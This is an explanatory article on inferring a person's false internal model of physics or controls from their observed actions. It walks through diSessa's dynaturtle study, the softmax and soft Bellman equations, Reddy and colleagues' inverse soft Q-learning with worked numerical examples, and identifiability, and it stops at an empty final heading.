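# Learning a person's internal model of the world from their actions: priors and regularisation

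## What an internal dynamics model is, and how it differs from goals, noise and planning errors

People choose actions by predicting their effects, and some of their predictions are repeatedly wrong in the same way. An internal dynamics model is the set of rules a person uses to make these predictions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposed a method for recovering these rules from recorded actions. It starts from the idea that a person who acts badly in the real world may be acting almost perfectly given how they believe the world works.

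In *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics*, diSessa (1982) watched a small group of sixth-grade pupils near Boston learn to control a "dynaturtle", an object on a computer screen that obeys Newton's laws of motion. The pupils could turn it in steps of 30 degrees or kick it in the direction it faced, and each kick added to whatever velocity it already had. In one game they had to hit a target up and to the right, as gently as possible. Most of them sent the dynaturtle straight up, waited until it was level with the target, and then kicked it to the right, expecting a right-angle turn. But the dynaturtle kept its upward motion and moved diagonally past the target. All the pupils came up with the sideways kick on their own, and they often complained loudly that the machine was broken.

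diSessa calls the expectation Aristotelian: an object goes where someone last pushed it. The pupils had already spent eight weeks with an ordinary screen turtle that moves wherever it points, so habit might seem to explain the mistake. Adults who had never used that turtle tried the same corner almost as uniformly.

Psychologists had found related errors in drawing tasks. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) asked college students to draw the path of a pendulum's ball after someone cuts the cord, and 75% got it wrong, according to *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* (Donley and Ashcraft, 1992). The best-known explanation is that people hold something like the medieval theory of impetus, in which a push gives an object a store of motion that gradually runs out. On this theory, the ball would briefly continue along its arc and then drop straight down. Vicovaro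 (2023), in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, notes that this is a reasonable rule of thumb in a world full of friction.

In the 1981 study's pendulum task, most people draw the path wrongly, but in many different ways. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, estimate that only 11% of the 1981 participants showed impetus beliefs, and when they repeated the drawing task nobody did. Reddy and colleagues cite the 1981 study for the claim that human judgements of projectile motion are closer to impetus theory than to Newton, which is too strong, at least for the pendulum. Because people's errors vary, an observer can't assign everyone the same false physics and has to infer each person's rules from their behaviour.

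### States, rewards and choices

To do this exactly, the observer writes the game down as a Markov decision process. The state, $s$, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the dynaturtle's position, its velocity and the way it faces. An action, $a$, is a key press. The reward, $R(s,a,s')$, is a number for how good an outcome is for the person on the task. The real dynamics, $T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ in the actual environment. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived separately at this framework as a way to infer what people want by observing what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions.

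The person believes that their actions have the effects described by the internal dynamics, $T(s'|s,a)$, or plans as if they do. The internal dynamics have the same form as the real dynamics.

People do not pick the best action every time, so the observer also needs a rule for imperfect choice. The soft Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the long-run value of an action for a person who picks better actions more often but not always. The softmax rule turns soft Q-values into probabilities:

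$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Only the differences matter. Two actions of equal value get 50% each, and an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the value of wherever the person expects to end up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[\gamma V(s') + R(s,a,s')\bigr], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

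Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $V(s)$ is a smoothed maximum, always above the best soft Q-value in that state. The first sum runs over the possible next states and weights each by its probability under $T$. A person with false internal dynamics plans using their own $T$, but the actual next state follows $T^{\text{real}}$.

Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the softmax rule by assuming that people always take the best option, but for reasons the observer can only partly see. The rule therefore does not have to mean that the person is careless.

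In a small invented version of the corner, the dynaturtle is drifting upward and is now level with the target. The pupil has two moves left and can either kick toward the target or brake, which cancels the motion. A hit is worth 5 and everything else is worth 0. The attempt ends with a hit or a miss, and $\gamma$ is 0.8.

Under the real dynamics, a kick now will miss, so its soft Q-value is 0. A brake leaves the dynaturtle at rest beside the target with one move to go. From there a kick hits and is worth 5, while a second brake does nothing and is worth 0, so the soft value of being at rest is $\log(e^5 + e^0) \approx 5.01$. After discounting by 0.8, the first brake is worth about 4.01. If a single entry in the pupil's model of the dynamics is changed, so that the pupil expects a kick to send even a moving dynaturtle straight at the target, a kick now is worth 5.

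| Action at the corner | Soft Q-value, real dynamics | Probability | Soft Q-value, pupil's dynamics | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick toward the target | 0 | 2% | 5 | 73% |
| Brake | 4.01 | 98% | 4.01 | 27% |

Both halves of the table use the same reward and choice rule, but one false expectation makes a move that was a rare mistake the usual choice.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, normally puts the real dynamics into these equations. Reddy and colleagues let $T$ differ from the real dynamics but assume that it stays fixed while the observer watches. This assumption suits someone who has practised with a system and still finds it awkward. diSessa's pupils only partly fit that description. After two weeks, none had completely lost the Aristotelian expectation, but several had found ways round it and could steer well in most situations.

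### Other explanations of the same bad kick

A single sideways kick that misses is weak evidence for any one explanation. The pupil may have a false internal model of the dynamics, but several other causes would produce the same key press.

Another possibility is that the pupil has an accurate dynamics model but an unusual reward, such as enjoying diagonal skids. That pupil would be pleased with the result, which diSessa's pupils were not. One boy, Jack, first tried to turn toward the target and shoot. The target lay at 45 degrees and the dynaturtle turned in steps of 30, so he could not aim at it, and he dropped the plan at once without complaint. When the corner failed, he could see no good reason for it. He tried again and again, added more kicks at the turning point, and grew frustrated. An observer who has only a log of key presses can distinguish the two goals by starting the dynaturtle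 from rest. A pupil who wants to hit the target will then line up as well as possible and kick toward it, while one who likes diagonal skids will first have to get the dynaturtle moving some other way.

The sideways kicks could also be slips of the finger. In the invented example, each sideways kick is about 41 times as likely under the false rule as under the real one, and a run of three is nearly 70,000 times as likely. Those figures depend on how careless the pupil is, and a very careless pupil would choose almost at random. But under the softmax rule, carelessness alone never makes the worse action more likely than the better one. If a pupil kicks sideways most of the time over a long series of attempts, slips alone can't explain it.

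Noise in what people perceive is a bigger problem, because it can bias their choices in one direction. Smith and colleagues had students watch a ball swinging on a screen and place a bucket to catch it after its release. The students tended to put the bucket too near the centre. A model that combined Newton's laws with uncertainty about the pendulum's distance and the ball's path closely reproduced the pattern of errors (correlation 0.92). People can therefore make consistent errors even with a correct dynamics model, so an observer has to account for what they could see before attributing the errors to a wrong one.

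Mistakes can also come from biases in planning, such as procrastination, which Reddy and colleagues note economists have described as discounting future effort relative to present effort. A pupil who procrastinates knows that the dynaturtle has to stop before it can turn, but finds braking tedious, keeps putting it off and finally settles for one quick kick. This pupil predicts the motion correctly but gives too little weight to the effort of braking later. Asking pupils to write out the whole sequence of keys before the game starts, when all the effort is still in the future, can distinguish this bias from a wrong dynamics model. The procrastinator will include the brake, while the pupil with Aristotelian dynamics will leave it out. Another test is to make the brake a single easy key, which should help the procrastinator but do little for the other pupil.

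The last alternative is a false belief about the current state. After a single kick, the dynaturtle takes about 15 seconds to reach the target, so a pupil who glances away might think it is standing still. If it were, a kick to the right would be the correct move under Newton's laws. This pupil understands the rules of motion but is mistaken about the dynaturtle's current velocity, and an on-screen arrow showing that velocity would correct the mistake. Jack and his classmates could see the dynaturtle moving upward but still expected the kick to turn it.

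Models of computer users already separate these two kinds of belief. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) describes a simulated user with one set of beliefs about how the pointing system behaves, such as its damping and stiffness, and another about where the target is. The beliefs about the system start close to the truth, with little uncertainty. The belief about the target starts centred on the initial position, with high uncertainty, to imitate a person who has not yet seen where the target appeared.

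### Planning with simpler rules than one knows

Reddy and colleagues also offer another interpretation of their assumption, in which people may understand the real dynamics perfectly but plan with a simplified version because they lack the mental resources to plan with the real one.

The saving can be very large. Rawat and Rust explain that when a planner divides each of $d$ variables into $N$ steps, the number of states grows as $N^d$. The dynaturtle needs two numbers for position, two for velocity and one for heading, so 20 steps for each gives $20^5$, or 3.2 million, states. The Aristotelian rule ignores earlier motion, so it doesn't need the two velocity numbers and has only $20^3$, or 8,000, states.

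diSessa's study contains a case that could go either way. A university student with a year of high school physics and most of a term of college physics used many of the same strategies as the children. diSessa concludes that her courses had hardly touched her naive physics. She might equally have known the law of inertia and had no time to plan with it, and her key presses would look much the same.

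Such a simplified rule is a belief in the sense that it guides what the person does, though the person would not assert it if asked. Experiments show that the physics people act on can differ from the physics they express. Smith and colleagues analysed 32 students who caught and released the ball on a screen and also drew its path on paper. Newton's laws with some uncertainty best described how 24 of them caught and released the ball, but only 7 drew paths roughly consistent with those laws.

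Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from results like this one. *Tangled Physics* describes a leading view that many of the early errors came from contrived tasks, and that they shrink or vanish in more lively and natural ones. Vicovaro's review collects errors that survive realistic conditions. In one experiment, people walked in a straight line carrying a ball and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because they had forgotten, or never believed, that the ball would keep moving forward. Vicovaro's cases show that people can still get the physics wrong when they act in a realistic setting. The pendulum results show that people's drawings of what they expect are a poor guide to how they will act, so the useful evidence for a model meant to explain steering is how people steer.

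The term "internal dynamics" covers both what a person sincerely but wrongly believes and the simplifications they use for convenience. An observer who only wants to predict the next kick in the same game can ignore the difference. It matters to a teacher, because explaining the game helps a pupil with a false belief, while a pupil who is short of planning time needs a slower game.

### Priors and regularisation

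Even when the other explanations have been ruled out, a person's actions can fit more than one internal model. A series of sideways kicks fits the rule that objects go where someone last pushed them, but it fits a much stranger rule equally well, that the kick key carries the dynaturtle to the target from anywhere on the screen. In the invented example, both rules make the kick worth 5 and the brake 4.01, so no number of kicks at that corner could show which rule the person believes. Reddy and colleagues faced the same problem more generally, because several internal models tend to explain the recorded actions equally well.

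A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which internal models are likely or allowed. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence:

$$P(T \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid T)\, P(T)$$

Suppose the observer initially thinks the Aristotelian rule is nine times as probable as the strange one. The kicks are equally likely under both rules, so the odds are still nine to one after the observer sees them, and the preference comes entirely from the prior.

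Regularisation is the broader term for any added constraint or penalty that favours some of the models that fit the data over others. A prior becomes a penalty if the program inferring the model adds $-\log P(T)$ to a score that measures how badly each model fits. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 for the Aristotelian rule and 2.30 for the strange rule. Other forms of regularisation don't state any probabilities. For example, the observer can allow the model only a few adjustable numbers, or require one set of dynamics to account for a person's behaviour on several tasks.

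Enough evidence will overcome a mild penalty on a model, provided that the evidence can distinguish that model from the others. But if a strict prior gives a model zero probability, more evidence cannot change that. For example, an observer who allows only rules in which momentum persists has excluded the rule Jack was using, and cannot recover it by recording more of his kicks.

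## How a dynamics model is fitted to observed actions

An ordinary program for learning dynamics needs records of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. It adjusts its model until its predictions match the recorded next states. Given a log of diSessa's dynaturtle game, such a program would learn Newton's laws, because the dynaturtle obeyed them throughout. The log would not contain the right-angle turn that the pupils expected, because it never happened.

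Reddy and colleagues point out that a person picks an action for the sake of the next state they expect, so the logged pairs of states and actions are indirect evidence of those expectations. To infer the expectations, the observer has to assume some internal dynamics, work out how someone who believed those dynamics would act, and compare that with what the person did.

In the invented corner from the previous section, a hit is worth 5 and braking is worth 4.01. Suppose a pupil reaches the corner ten times, kicks sideways seven times and brakes three times. Let $p$ be the probability the pupil assigns to a kick hitting the target. The kick's soft Q-value is $5p$. Under the softmax rule, the difference between two actions' soft Q-values equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The kick must therefore be worth about 4.86 to the pupil, which makes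 $p$ about 0.97. An ordinary program would estimate $p$ as 0 from the same ten attempts, because every kick missed.

A line of algebra is enough to find one unknown number, but a whole dynamics model can have thousands, and each can affect the value of every action that comes before the transition it describes.

### Choosing from a list of misconceptions

Listing the plausible misconceptions and testing each one can keep the search small. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, did this for students. They treat each candidate belief as a complete set of dynamics, compute the Q-values of a student who holds it, and turn those into action probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the student picks the better action, and the softmax rule used so far has $\beta = 1$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability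 of each candidate, and the prior can favour misconceptions that teachers know are common.

They tested the method on 25 people who were learning to fly a simulated spaceship with unlabelled buttons. Each button usually moved the ship in one direction or else moved it at random. The participants alternated between trying out buttons and planning flights, in which they entered a series of presses to take the ship to a given place. They also used drop-down menus to report what they thought each button did. For the buttons that people used, the most probable candidate matched their stated beliefs in 73% of flight plans. When a flight plan was ambiguous, the method tended to spread probability evenly over the beliefs that fitted. A longer article by the same researchers, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two laboratory experiments in which the method was about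 as accurate as human observers. Human observers are a useful baseline because they would also misinterpret some of the ambiguous presses.

The 2012 report also covers a school game in which 127 students played as a microbe and bought mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. The candidate models differed in how many of each a student might think ideal. The inferred beliefs predicted scores on a later test. Students whose inferred ideal was a moderate number scored best, as expected, since the game requires both but having too many wastes resources. This is weaker evidence than the spaceship experiment, because a good student could do well on the test for many reasons.

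A list of candidates works when the possible misconceptions are known in advance, but it becomes unmanageable when beliefs vary by degree. If the dynamics contain eight unknown numbers and the observer tries ten values for each, there are 100 million candidates, and the observer must solve the planning problem again for each one.

The work on the spaceship and the microbe game could only choose from a discrete set of candidates. Reddy and colleagues describe this whole line of work that way, but the description doesn't fit the later work on algebra, which they also cite. Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, describe a student with six numbers. One is the probability of forgetting to change a term's sign when moving it across an equation, so that $2x + 3 = 6$ becomes $2x = 6 + 3$. Others cover further wrong rules and arithmetic slips, and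 the last is $\beta$. Since most of these numbers can take any value in a range, the program explores them by repeated random sampling, and it still has to compute approximate Q-values for every sample. With simulated students, the median error was below 0.25 for $\beta$, which has a wider range, and below 0.1 for the other five numbers.

Identifying a person's misconception does not necessarily help to correct it. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths gave people a video and practice problems on either their weakest skill, as estimated by the program, or a skill chosen at random. Among the 164 people who finished, both groups improved and neither reliably improved more. People did gain more from practising a skill they were far from mastering than one they had nearly mastered, so the diagnoses contained some useful information. The researchers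 had foreseen that targeting might make little difference, because someone who struggles with algebra may struggle with several skills at once, and then almost any lesson helps.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues' method, inverse soft Q-learning, adjusts the dynamics and the Q-values together and penalises disagreement between them, so it does not have to solve a planning problem for each candidate dynamics model.

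The observer has $n$ training tasks and knows the reward $R_i$ for each task $i$. In principle the method could also work with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that not knowing them usually makes the correct dynamics too hard to learn. In the corner example, if a hit were worth 10 to the pupil instead of 5, the same seven kicks would imply a $p$ of 0.88 instead of 0.97.

Each task gets its own Q-function, $Q_{\theta_i}$, with adjustable numbers $\theta_i$, because the value of an action depends on what the person is trying to do. All tasks share one dynamics model, $T_\phi$, with adjustable numbers $\phi$. In a small world with separate squares, $\theta_i$ can be a table with one entry for each state and action, and $\phi$ a table of probabilities with one entry for each state, action and next state. In larger worlds, Reddy and colleagues use small neural networks for the Q-functions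 and compact formulas for the dynamics.

The recorded actions constrain the Q-functions directly. The softmax rule turns each $Q_{\theta_i}$ into a policy $\pi_{\theta_i}$, and the program sums $-\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s)$ over all recorded actions. An action with a probability of 70% under the policy adds 0.36 to this total, and one with a probability of 2% adds 3.9. A low total means the policy fits the behaviour well.

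Minimising that total alone would reveal nothing about the dynamics, because the program could pick whatever Q-values reproduce the person's habits. The Q-values also have to be the ones that a planner would get from $T_\phi$. The soft Bellman error measures how far they are from that:

$$\delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a) = Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \int T_\phi(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\theta_i}(s')\bigr]\,ds'$$

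This is the soft Bellman equation with all the terms moved to one side and an integral in place of the sum, so it also covers continuous states. Reddy and colleagues define the ideal solution as the set of numbers that fits the actions best while keeping $\delta$ at exactly zero for every task, state and action.

Such a requirement is hard to enforce exactly, so they use the penalty method, a standard technique that replaces a strict constraint with a charge for breaking it. The program then minimises a single cost:

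$$c(\theta,\phi) = -\sum_{i}\,\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \int \sum_{i,\,a} \delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a)^2 \, ds$$

The first part is the total misfit to the recorded actions, where $D_i$ is the set of demonstrations for task $i$. The second part sums the squared Bellman errors over all tasks, states and actions, including actions the person never took. Squaring penalises an overestimate as much as an equal underestimate. The weight $\rho$ sets how heavily these errors count relative to the misfit, and the factor of one half simplifies the derivative.

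The observed actions change the Q-values, which in turn change the dynamics. Suppose that the program starts with Newton's laws and the log contains many sideways kicks. To reduce the misfit, the program raises the Q-value of kicking. That Q-value is now higher than the kick's predicted result justifies, so the Bellman error grows. The program can shrink this error by lowering the Q-value again, which brings back the misfit, or by changing $\phi$ so that the predicted result of the kick is better. The second option lowers the total loss and moves the dynamics toward what the pupil expects. In practice, Adam, a common optimisation procedure, adjusts $\theta$ and $\phi$ together in many small steps.

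The textbook penalty method solves the problem repeatedly, increasing the weight $\rho$ each time, and its solutions approach those of the strictly constrained problem. Very large weights make the calculation slow and prone to numerical error. Reddy and colleagues instead keep $\rho$ constant, at 2 in their navigation test and at 0.002 in a grid world and a landing game.

### Two shortcuts for continuous states

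The cost function contains an integral over all states. When the state includes continuous positions and velocities, no program can compute this integral exactly, so Reddy and colleagues check the Bellman equation only at a sample of states and actions, which they collect by running a random policy in the real environment.

The Bellman equation may still fail wherever it isn't checked. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that even one missing check can allow large errors. Its smallest example has two states and every reward is 0, so every true value is also 0. The data contain a step from one state to the other but nothing about what follows. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, a program can give the starting state a value of 8 and the next one a value of 10, and the equation holds exactly in the data, since $8 = 0.8 \times 10$. Infinitely many other pairs of wrong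 values also satisfy it.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found the problem in standard benchmarks. Programs that directly minimised the Bellman error on data from a different policy ended with errors near zero but badly wrong values, even for states and actions in the data. These programs estimated the value of a known policy and did not infer human beliefs, but the error they minimised has the same form as the penalty in inverse soft Q-learning. Reddy and colleagues' program has some protection because its Q-values must also fit the person's recorded actions. One kind of error that Fujimoto and colleagues describe does no harm here. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a program can overestimate every value by 100 and have a Bellman error of only 1, but the softmax rule uses only the differences between values, so the policy stays the same.

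False beliefs also make fitting harder. The Bellman equation compares the present state with the next state the person *expects*, and random behaviour in the real environment may rarely or never produce that state. Its Q-value then has to be estimated from other states.

In the reviews released by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, two of the three reviewers worried about the sampling. One expected high-variance estimates. The other found it unclear how to choose the random policy, which strongly affects what the program checks. The published appendix gives the number of random runs but no rule for choosing the policy.

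The other shortcut simplifies the integral inside the Bellman error, which averages over all the next states the person thinks possible. Reddy and colleagues make the internal dynamics deterministic, so the person expects exactly one next state after each action and the average reduces to a single term. They mention random sampling of next states as an alternative.

A deterministic model cannot represent doubt. At the corner, it must treat the pupil as expecting a kick either to hit or to miss, so the chance of kicking can only be 73% or 2%. It also cannot describe a participant in the spaceship experiment who correctly thinks that a button moves the ship at random. One of the NIPS reviewers called determinism the easy route and cited research suggesting that people take uncertainty into account, for instance when they catch a ball. If someone steers well clear of an edge because they are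 unsure how far they will slide, a deterministic model has to attribute the caution to something else, perhaps a firm belief that they will slide a long way.

### A simulated user who ignores inertia

To find out whether the method still works with both shortcuts, Reddy and colleagues built a simple navigation task. A simulated user steers a point across a square with sides of length 1, using four arrow keys, and tries to reach a target as quickly as possible. The state is the point's position, $(x, y)$, and its velocity, $(v_x, v_y)$. A key press $(u_x, u_y)$ is $\pm 0.01$ in one direction and 0 in the other. With primes marking the values one step later, the state changes according to

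$$\begin{aligned} x' &= x + a_{13}\,v_x + b_{11}\,u_x, \qquad & v_x' &= a_{33}\,v_x + b_{31}\,u_x, \\ y' &= y + a_{24}\,v_y + b_{22}\,u_y, \qquad & v_y' &= a_{44}\,v_y + b_{42}\,u_y. \end{aligned}$$

In the real environment, a key press changes the point's velocity, which then persists. The simulated user plans as if a key press moved the point directly and the point then stopped.

| Parameters | What they control | Real value | Value recovered from the user's actions |
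|---|---|---|---|
| $a_{13}, a_{24}$ | How far the current velocity carries the point in this step | 1 | 1 |
| $a_{33}, a_{44}$ | How much of the velocity persists into the next step | 1 | 0 |
| $b_{11}, b_{22}$ | How far a key press moves the point directly | 0 | 1 |
| $b_{31}, b_{42}$ | How much a key press changes the velocity | 1 | 0 |

Key presses can reveal this belief. Suppose the point starts at rest at a horizontal position of 0.30, level with a target at 0.55, and the user has to get within 0.02 of the target. After six presses of the right arrow, the point is at 0.45 and moving 0.06 per step. Someone who understands inertia would now press left, because the point would coast to 0.51 and then, slightly slowed, to 0.56, inside the target. The simulated user expects the point to stop after this step, at 0.52 after a right press or 0.50 after a left one, and so presses right again.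 The point moves to 0.51 and then to 0.58, jumping over the target. The user presses left from then on, but the point drifts as far as 0.79 before it turns back. With a target near the edge of the square, the same mistake would carry the point out of bounds. Reddy and colleagues saw their user's paths swing back and forth around the target or leave the square.

An ordinary learning program would recover the real values from this one run, at least for horizontal motion, because the point always moves according to them. The evidence for the values in the user's internal model is in choices such as the seventh press.

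Reddy and colleagues used 49 training tasks and 1,000 demonstrations of each. In every attempt, the point started at rest in a random place, and the attempt ended when the point reached the target, left the square or took 200 steps. For each task, a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units represented the Q-function. The dynamics model had the eight numbers in the table, each between 0 and 1. The program checked the Bellman equation at states from 500 random runs.

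The program recovered all eight numbers correctly. It found that the user expected velocity to vanish and key presses to move the point directly. It left $a_{13}$ and $a_{24}$ at their real values, which were also the values in the user's internal model.

This is good evidence that the sampled, deterministic version can find the right answer, but the conditions were very favourable. The user was a program that chose its actions exactly as the method assumes, and the dynamics model had the right form, so only its eight parameters had to be estimated. Every correct value was also at one end of the permitted range, where the limits would stop an estimate from overshooting. A user who thought that half the velocity persists would have been a harder test. The 49,000 demonstrations were also far more than any person could provide.

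### Is the Bellman equation still a constraint?

One NIPS reviewer argued that once a penalty replaces the constraint, the squared Bellman error is simply a second objective, and that the paper would be clearer if it presented the cost as the sum of two goals. The reviewer added that this would remove the optimistic assumption that the error can reach zero.

The difference matters most when the dynamics model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent what the person believes. For the pupil who kicked seven times in ten, this would happen if the observer's model allowed only Newtonian motion, so that $p$ had to be 0. If the Bellman equation held strictly, the policy would then give each kick a probability of 2%, and the total misfit would be 28.2. Such a poor fit would show the observer that something was wrong with the model.

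With a penalty, the program can violate the equation instead. If $\rho$ is 2 and the values of later states stay fixed, the best solution raises the kick's Q-value from 0 to 1.71 and lowers the brake's from 4.01 to 2.29. The policy then gives a kick a probability of 36%, and the objective, including the penalty, falls to 14.4. If $\rho$ is 0.002, the probability reaches 70%, the rate at which the pupil kicked, and the penalty is about 0.01. The Q-values then describe the pupil's habits very well, but they no longer follow from the dynamics. If the model lets $p$ vary, the program can set it to 0.97, which matches the kick rate and satisfies the equation exactly, whatever the value of $\rho$.

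These weights have a different effect in a real problem, where the two sums cover many more actions and states. But an observer who uses this method should check the remaining Bellman error as well as the fit to the actions, since a good fit alone may mean only that the Q-functions no longer depend on the dynamics.

The published paper still calls the Bellman equation a constraint and says that the penalty method solves the problem approximately. Its main defence is that the approximate solutions did not differ significantly from exact ones in a small grid world, where exact solutions are possible. This suggests that the approximation is numerically sound, but it doesn't settle the reviewer's point, because the model could represent the simulated users' beliefs.

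Another reviewer called the penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable, and would have preferred to derive the model of the person and the fitting procedure from a single optimisation problem. A later approach does without the penalty. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the policy as the solution of the planning problem under the current internal dynamics, and solve that problem anew whenever the dynamics change. To decide how to change them, they use the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each adjustable number:

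$$\nabla \log \pi(a|s) = \nabla Q(s,a) - \sum_{\tilde{a}} \pi(\tilde{a}|s)\, \nabla Q(s,\tilde{a})$$

A change in the dynamics makes the recorded action more probable if it raises that action's Q-value by more than the average rise across all actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each one. The program calculates the effect on one Q-value by adding up the effects of the change at every step of the future that the person expects after the action.

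At the corner, this method would also arrive at a $p$ of 0.97, without requiring a choice of weight. Given a model that allowed only Newtonian motion, it would keep the misfit of 28.2, so the problem would stay visible. The drawback is that it has to plan repeatedly. Wei and colleagues note that earlier methods could do this exactly in small worlds by using tables of values, but that it is intractable in large ones. Their own program improves the policy in small steps, faster than it changes the dynamics, and estimates the gradients from simulated runs. The policy therefore only approximately matches the dynamics here too, but this is because computing time is limited, not because a mismatch helps to explain the actions.

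### Near-optimal behaviour under a very wrong model

The reviewer who raised the point about two objectives also questioned the method's underlying assumption that a person's beliefs about the dynamics can be completely wrong while their planning with those beliefs is nearly perfect. The reviewer wanted a more principled way to combine errors in the model with errors in planning, and a clearer account of the method's limits.

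If the assumption fails, the program will attribute a pupil's errors to the wrong cause. Suppose a pupil understands the dynaturtle perfectly but is careless, with a $\beta$ of 0.3 instead of 1. At the corner, this pupil would kick sideways about 20% of the time. A program that takes $\beta$ to be 1 would have to explain those kicks by a mistaken belief about the dynamics. It would infer that the pupil thinks a sideways kick has a slightly better than even chance of hitting the target.

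Reddy and colleagues offer several replies. One, described in the previous section, is that people may plan well with a simplified model because planning with the real one is too demanding. If so, the assumption of good planning is more plausible for a wrong model than for the right one, provided the wrong model is simpler. But a user who has mixed up the controls has a model just as complicated as the real one, so the argument can't cover every false belief.

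Other evidence comes from a landing game, which people played better when a program used the inferred dynamics to correct their controls. This help would probably have failed if the inferred model were unrelated to how people steered. But the model need not represent their beliefs accurately, since one that absorbed some of their planning errors could also be useful for correcting those errors.

Reddy and colleagues also restrict how wrong the inferred dynamics can be by adding constraints, which later sections describe, and by keeping the models small. They say that larger models would need better regularisation and that their own models for continuous tasks have at most seven parameters, although the navigation model has eight. For the landing game, they return to a list of candidates, which are 100 randomly drawn settings of the game's physics.

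The method needs people to pursue a reward the observer knows. In a video game the score provides one, but a reviewer asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a prescribed reward in a real application, a question the paper does not fully answer. The method also cannot handle beliefs that change, and the same reviewer wondered how a person could keep the same false beliefs while watching their actions go wrong for a whole attempt. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths's spaceship experiment suggests a partial remedy, because its participants planned their flights separately from the phases in which they tried the buttons and learned from the results.

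In their algebra work, Rafferty and Griffiths account for carelessness more directly, by estimating $\beta$ for each student along with the wrong rules. They treat a very low value as a possible sign that the model does not fit that student at all. Estimating $\beta$ would not help if the observer saw pupils only at the corner, because a careless pupil with the right physics and a careful one with a mild misconception kick equally often there. The observer would also need to see both pupils in a situation where their physics agree, such as at rest beside the target, where the careful pupil almost always kicks and the careless one brakes nearly a fifth of the time.

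## Why the same actions fit many internal models

Even if a person plans exactly as the softmax rule assumes, and the observer knows the reward, the person's actions can fit many different internal dynamics. A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show this. A person in cell 3 wants to reach cell 5. In reality, the left key moves the person left and the right key moves them right, but the person presses the left key.

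The person may have mixed up the keys and think that the left key moves them one step right, or they may think that it takes them from cell 3 straight to cell 5. Pressing left makes sense under either belief.

Suppose that reaching cell 5 is worth 5 and ends the attempt, that $\gamma$ is 0.8, and that the person can press as many keys as they like. If they believe the keys are swapped everywhere, pressing left in cell 3 has a soft Q-value of 4.18 and pressing right has one of 3.27, so they press left 71% of the time. If they expect the jump in cell 3 and believe the keys are swapped everywhere else, the values are 5 for left and 3.64 for right, and they press left 80% of the time. One press is weak evidence for either belief, but after roughly 160 presses in cell 3 the observer could expect odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the correct belief.

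Other pairs of beliefs can't be told apart by observing more presses. Suppose the person thinks that the left key in cell 3 has a 52.6% chance of jumping to cell 5 and otherwise sends them back to cell 2. The jump is worth 5 and landing in cell 2 is worth 3.27, so pressing left is worth $0.526 \times 5 + 0.474 \times 3.27 = 4.18$, the same as with swapped keys. The soft Bellman equation uses only this average, so every other value in the corridor also stays the same, and the person presses each key equally often in every cell under either belief.

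| What the person thinks the left key does in cell 3 | How often they press it there |
|---|---|
| Moves one step left (the real dynamics) | 29% |
| Moves one step right | 71% |
| Jumps to cell 5 | 80% |
| Jumps to cell 5 with a 52.6% chance, otherwise moves to cell 2 | 71% |

A model is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The internal dynamics in the corridor are not identifiable from this one task.

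### Can one task be explained by a model that always reaches the goal?

Reddy and colleagues describe a more extreme form of the problem. They say that demonstrations on a single task can be explained by internal dynamics that always predict the best next state for that task, whatever the current state or action. In the corridor, these dynamics would predict that every key leads to cell 5 from every cell.

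The softmax rule contradicts this, because a model in which every action works equally well can only explain someone who presses keys at random. If both keys lead to cell 5, both are worth 5, and the person should press each half the time. Suppose the log contains 100 presses in cell 3, of which 71 are on the left key. The total misfit is 69.3 if every key leads to the goal and 60.2 if the person has swapped the keys, which makes the log about 9,000 times as likely under swapped keys.

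A degenerate solution exists only if it treats the keys differently, so that the keys the person uses lead to the goal and the keys they don't use lead somewhere else. A person who believed that the left key goes to cell 5 from anywhere and the right key does nothing would press left 66% of the time. This gives a misfit of 60.8, almost as low as with swapped keys. Like the magical kick in the dynaturtle game, this solution restates the person's habits as facts about the world, so the observer learns nothing about how the person thinks the corridor works. A second task, such as reaching cell 1, would count against it, because neither key would lead there.

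The claim is more accurate for the program that Reddy and colleagues ran than for the person it is meant to describe. In the grid world, they used a penalty weight of 0.002. With that weight, the program could keep dynamics in which every key leads to cell 5 and still set the Q-values in cell 3 to match the 71 presses, incurring a penalty there of about 0.0004.

### How many tasks would be enough?

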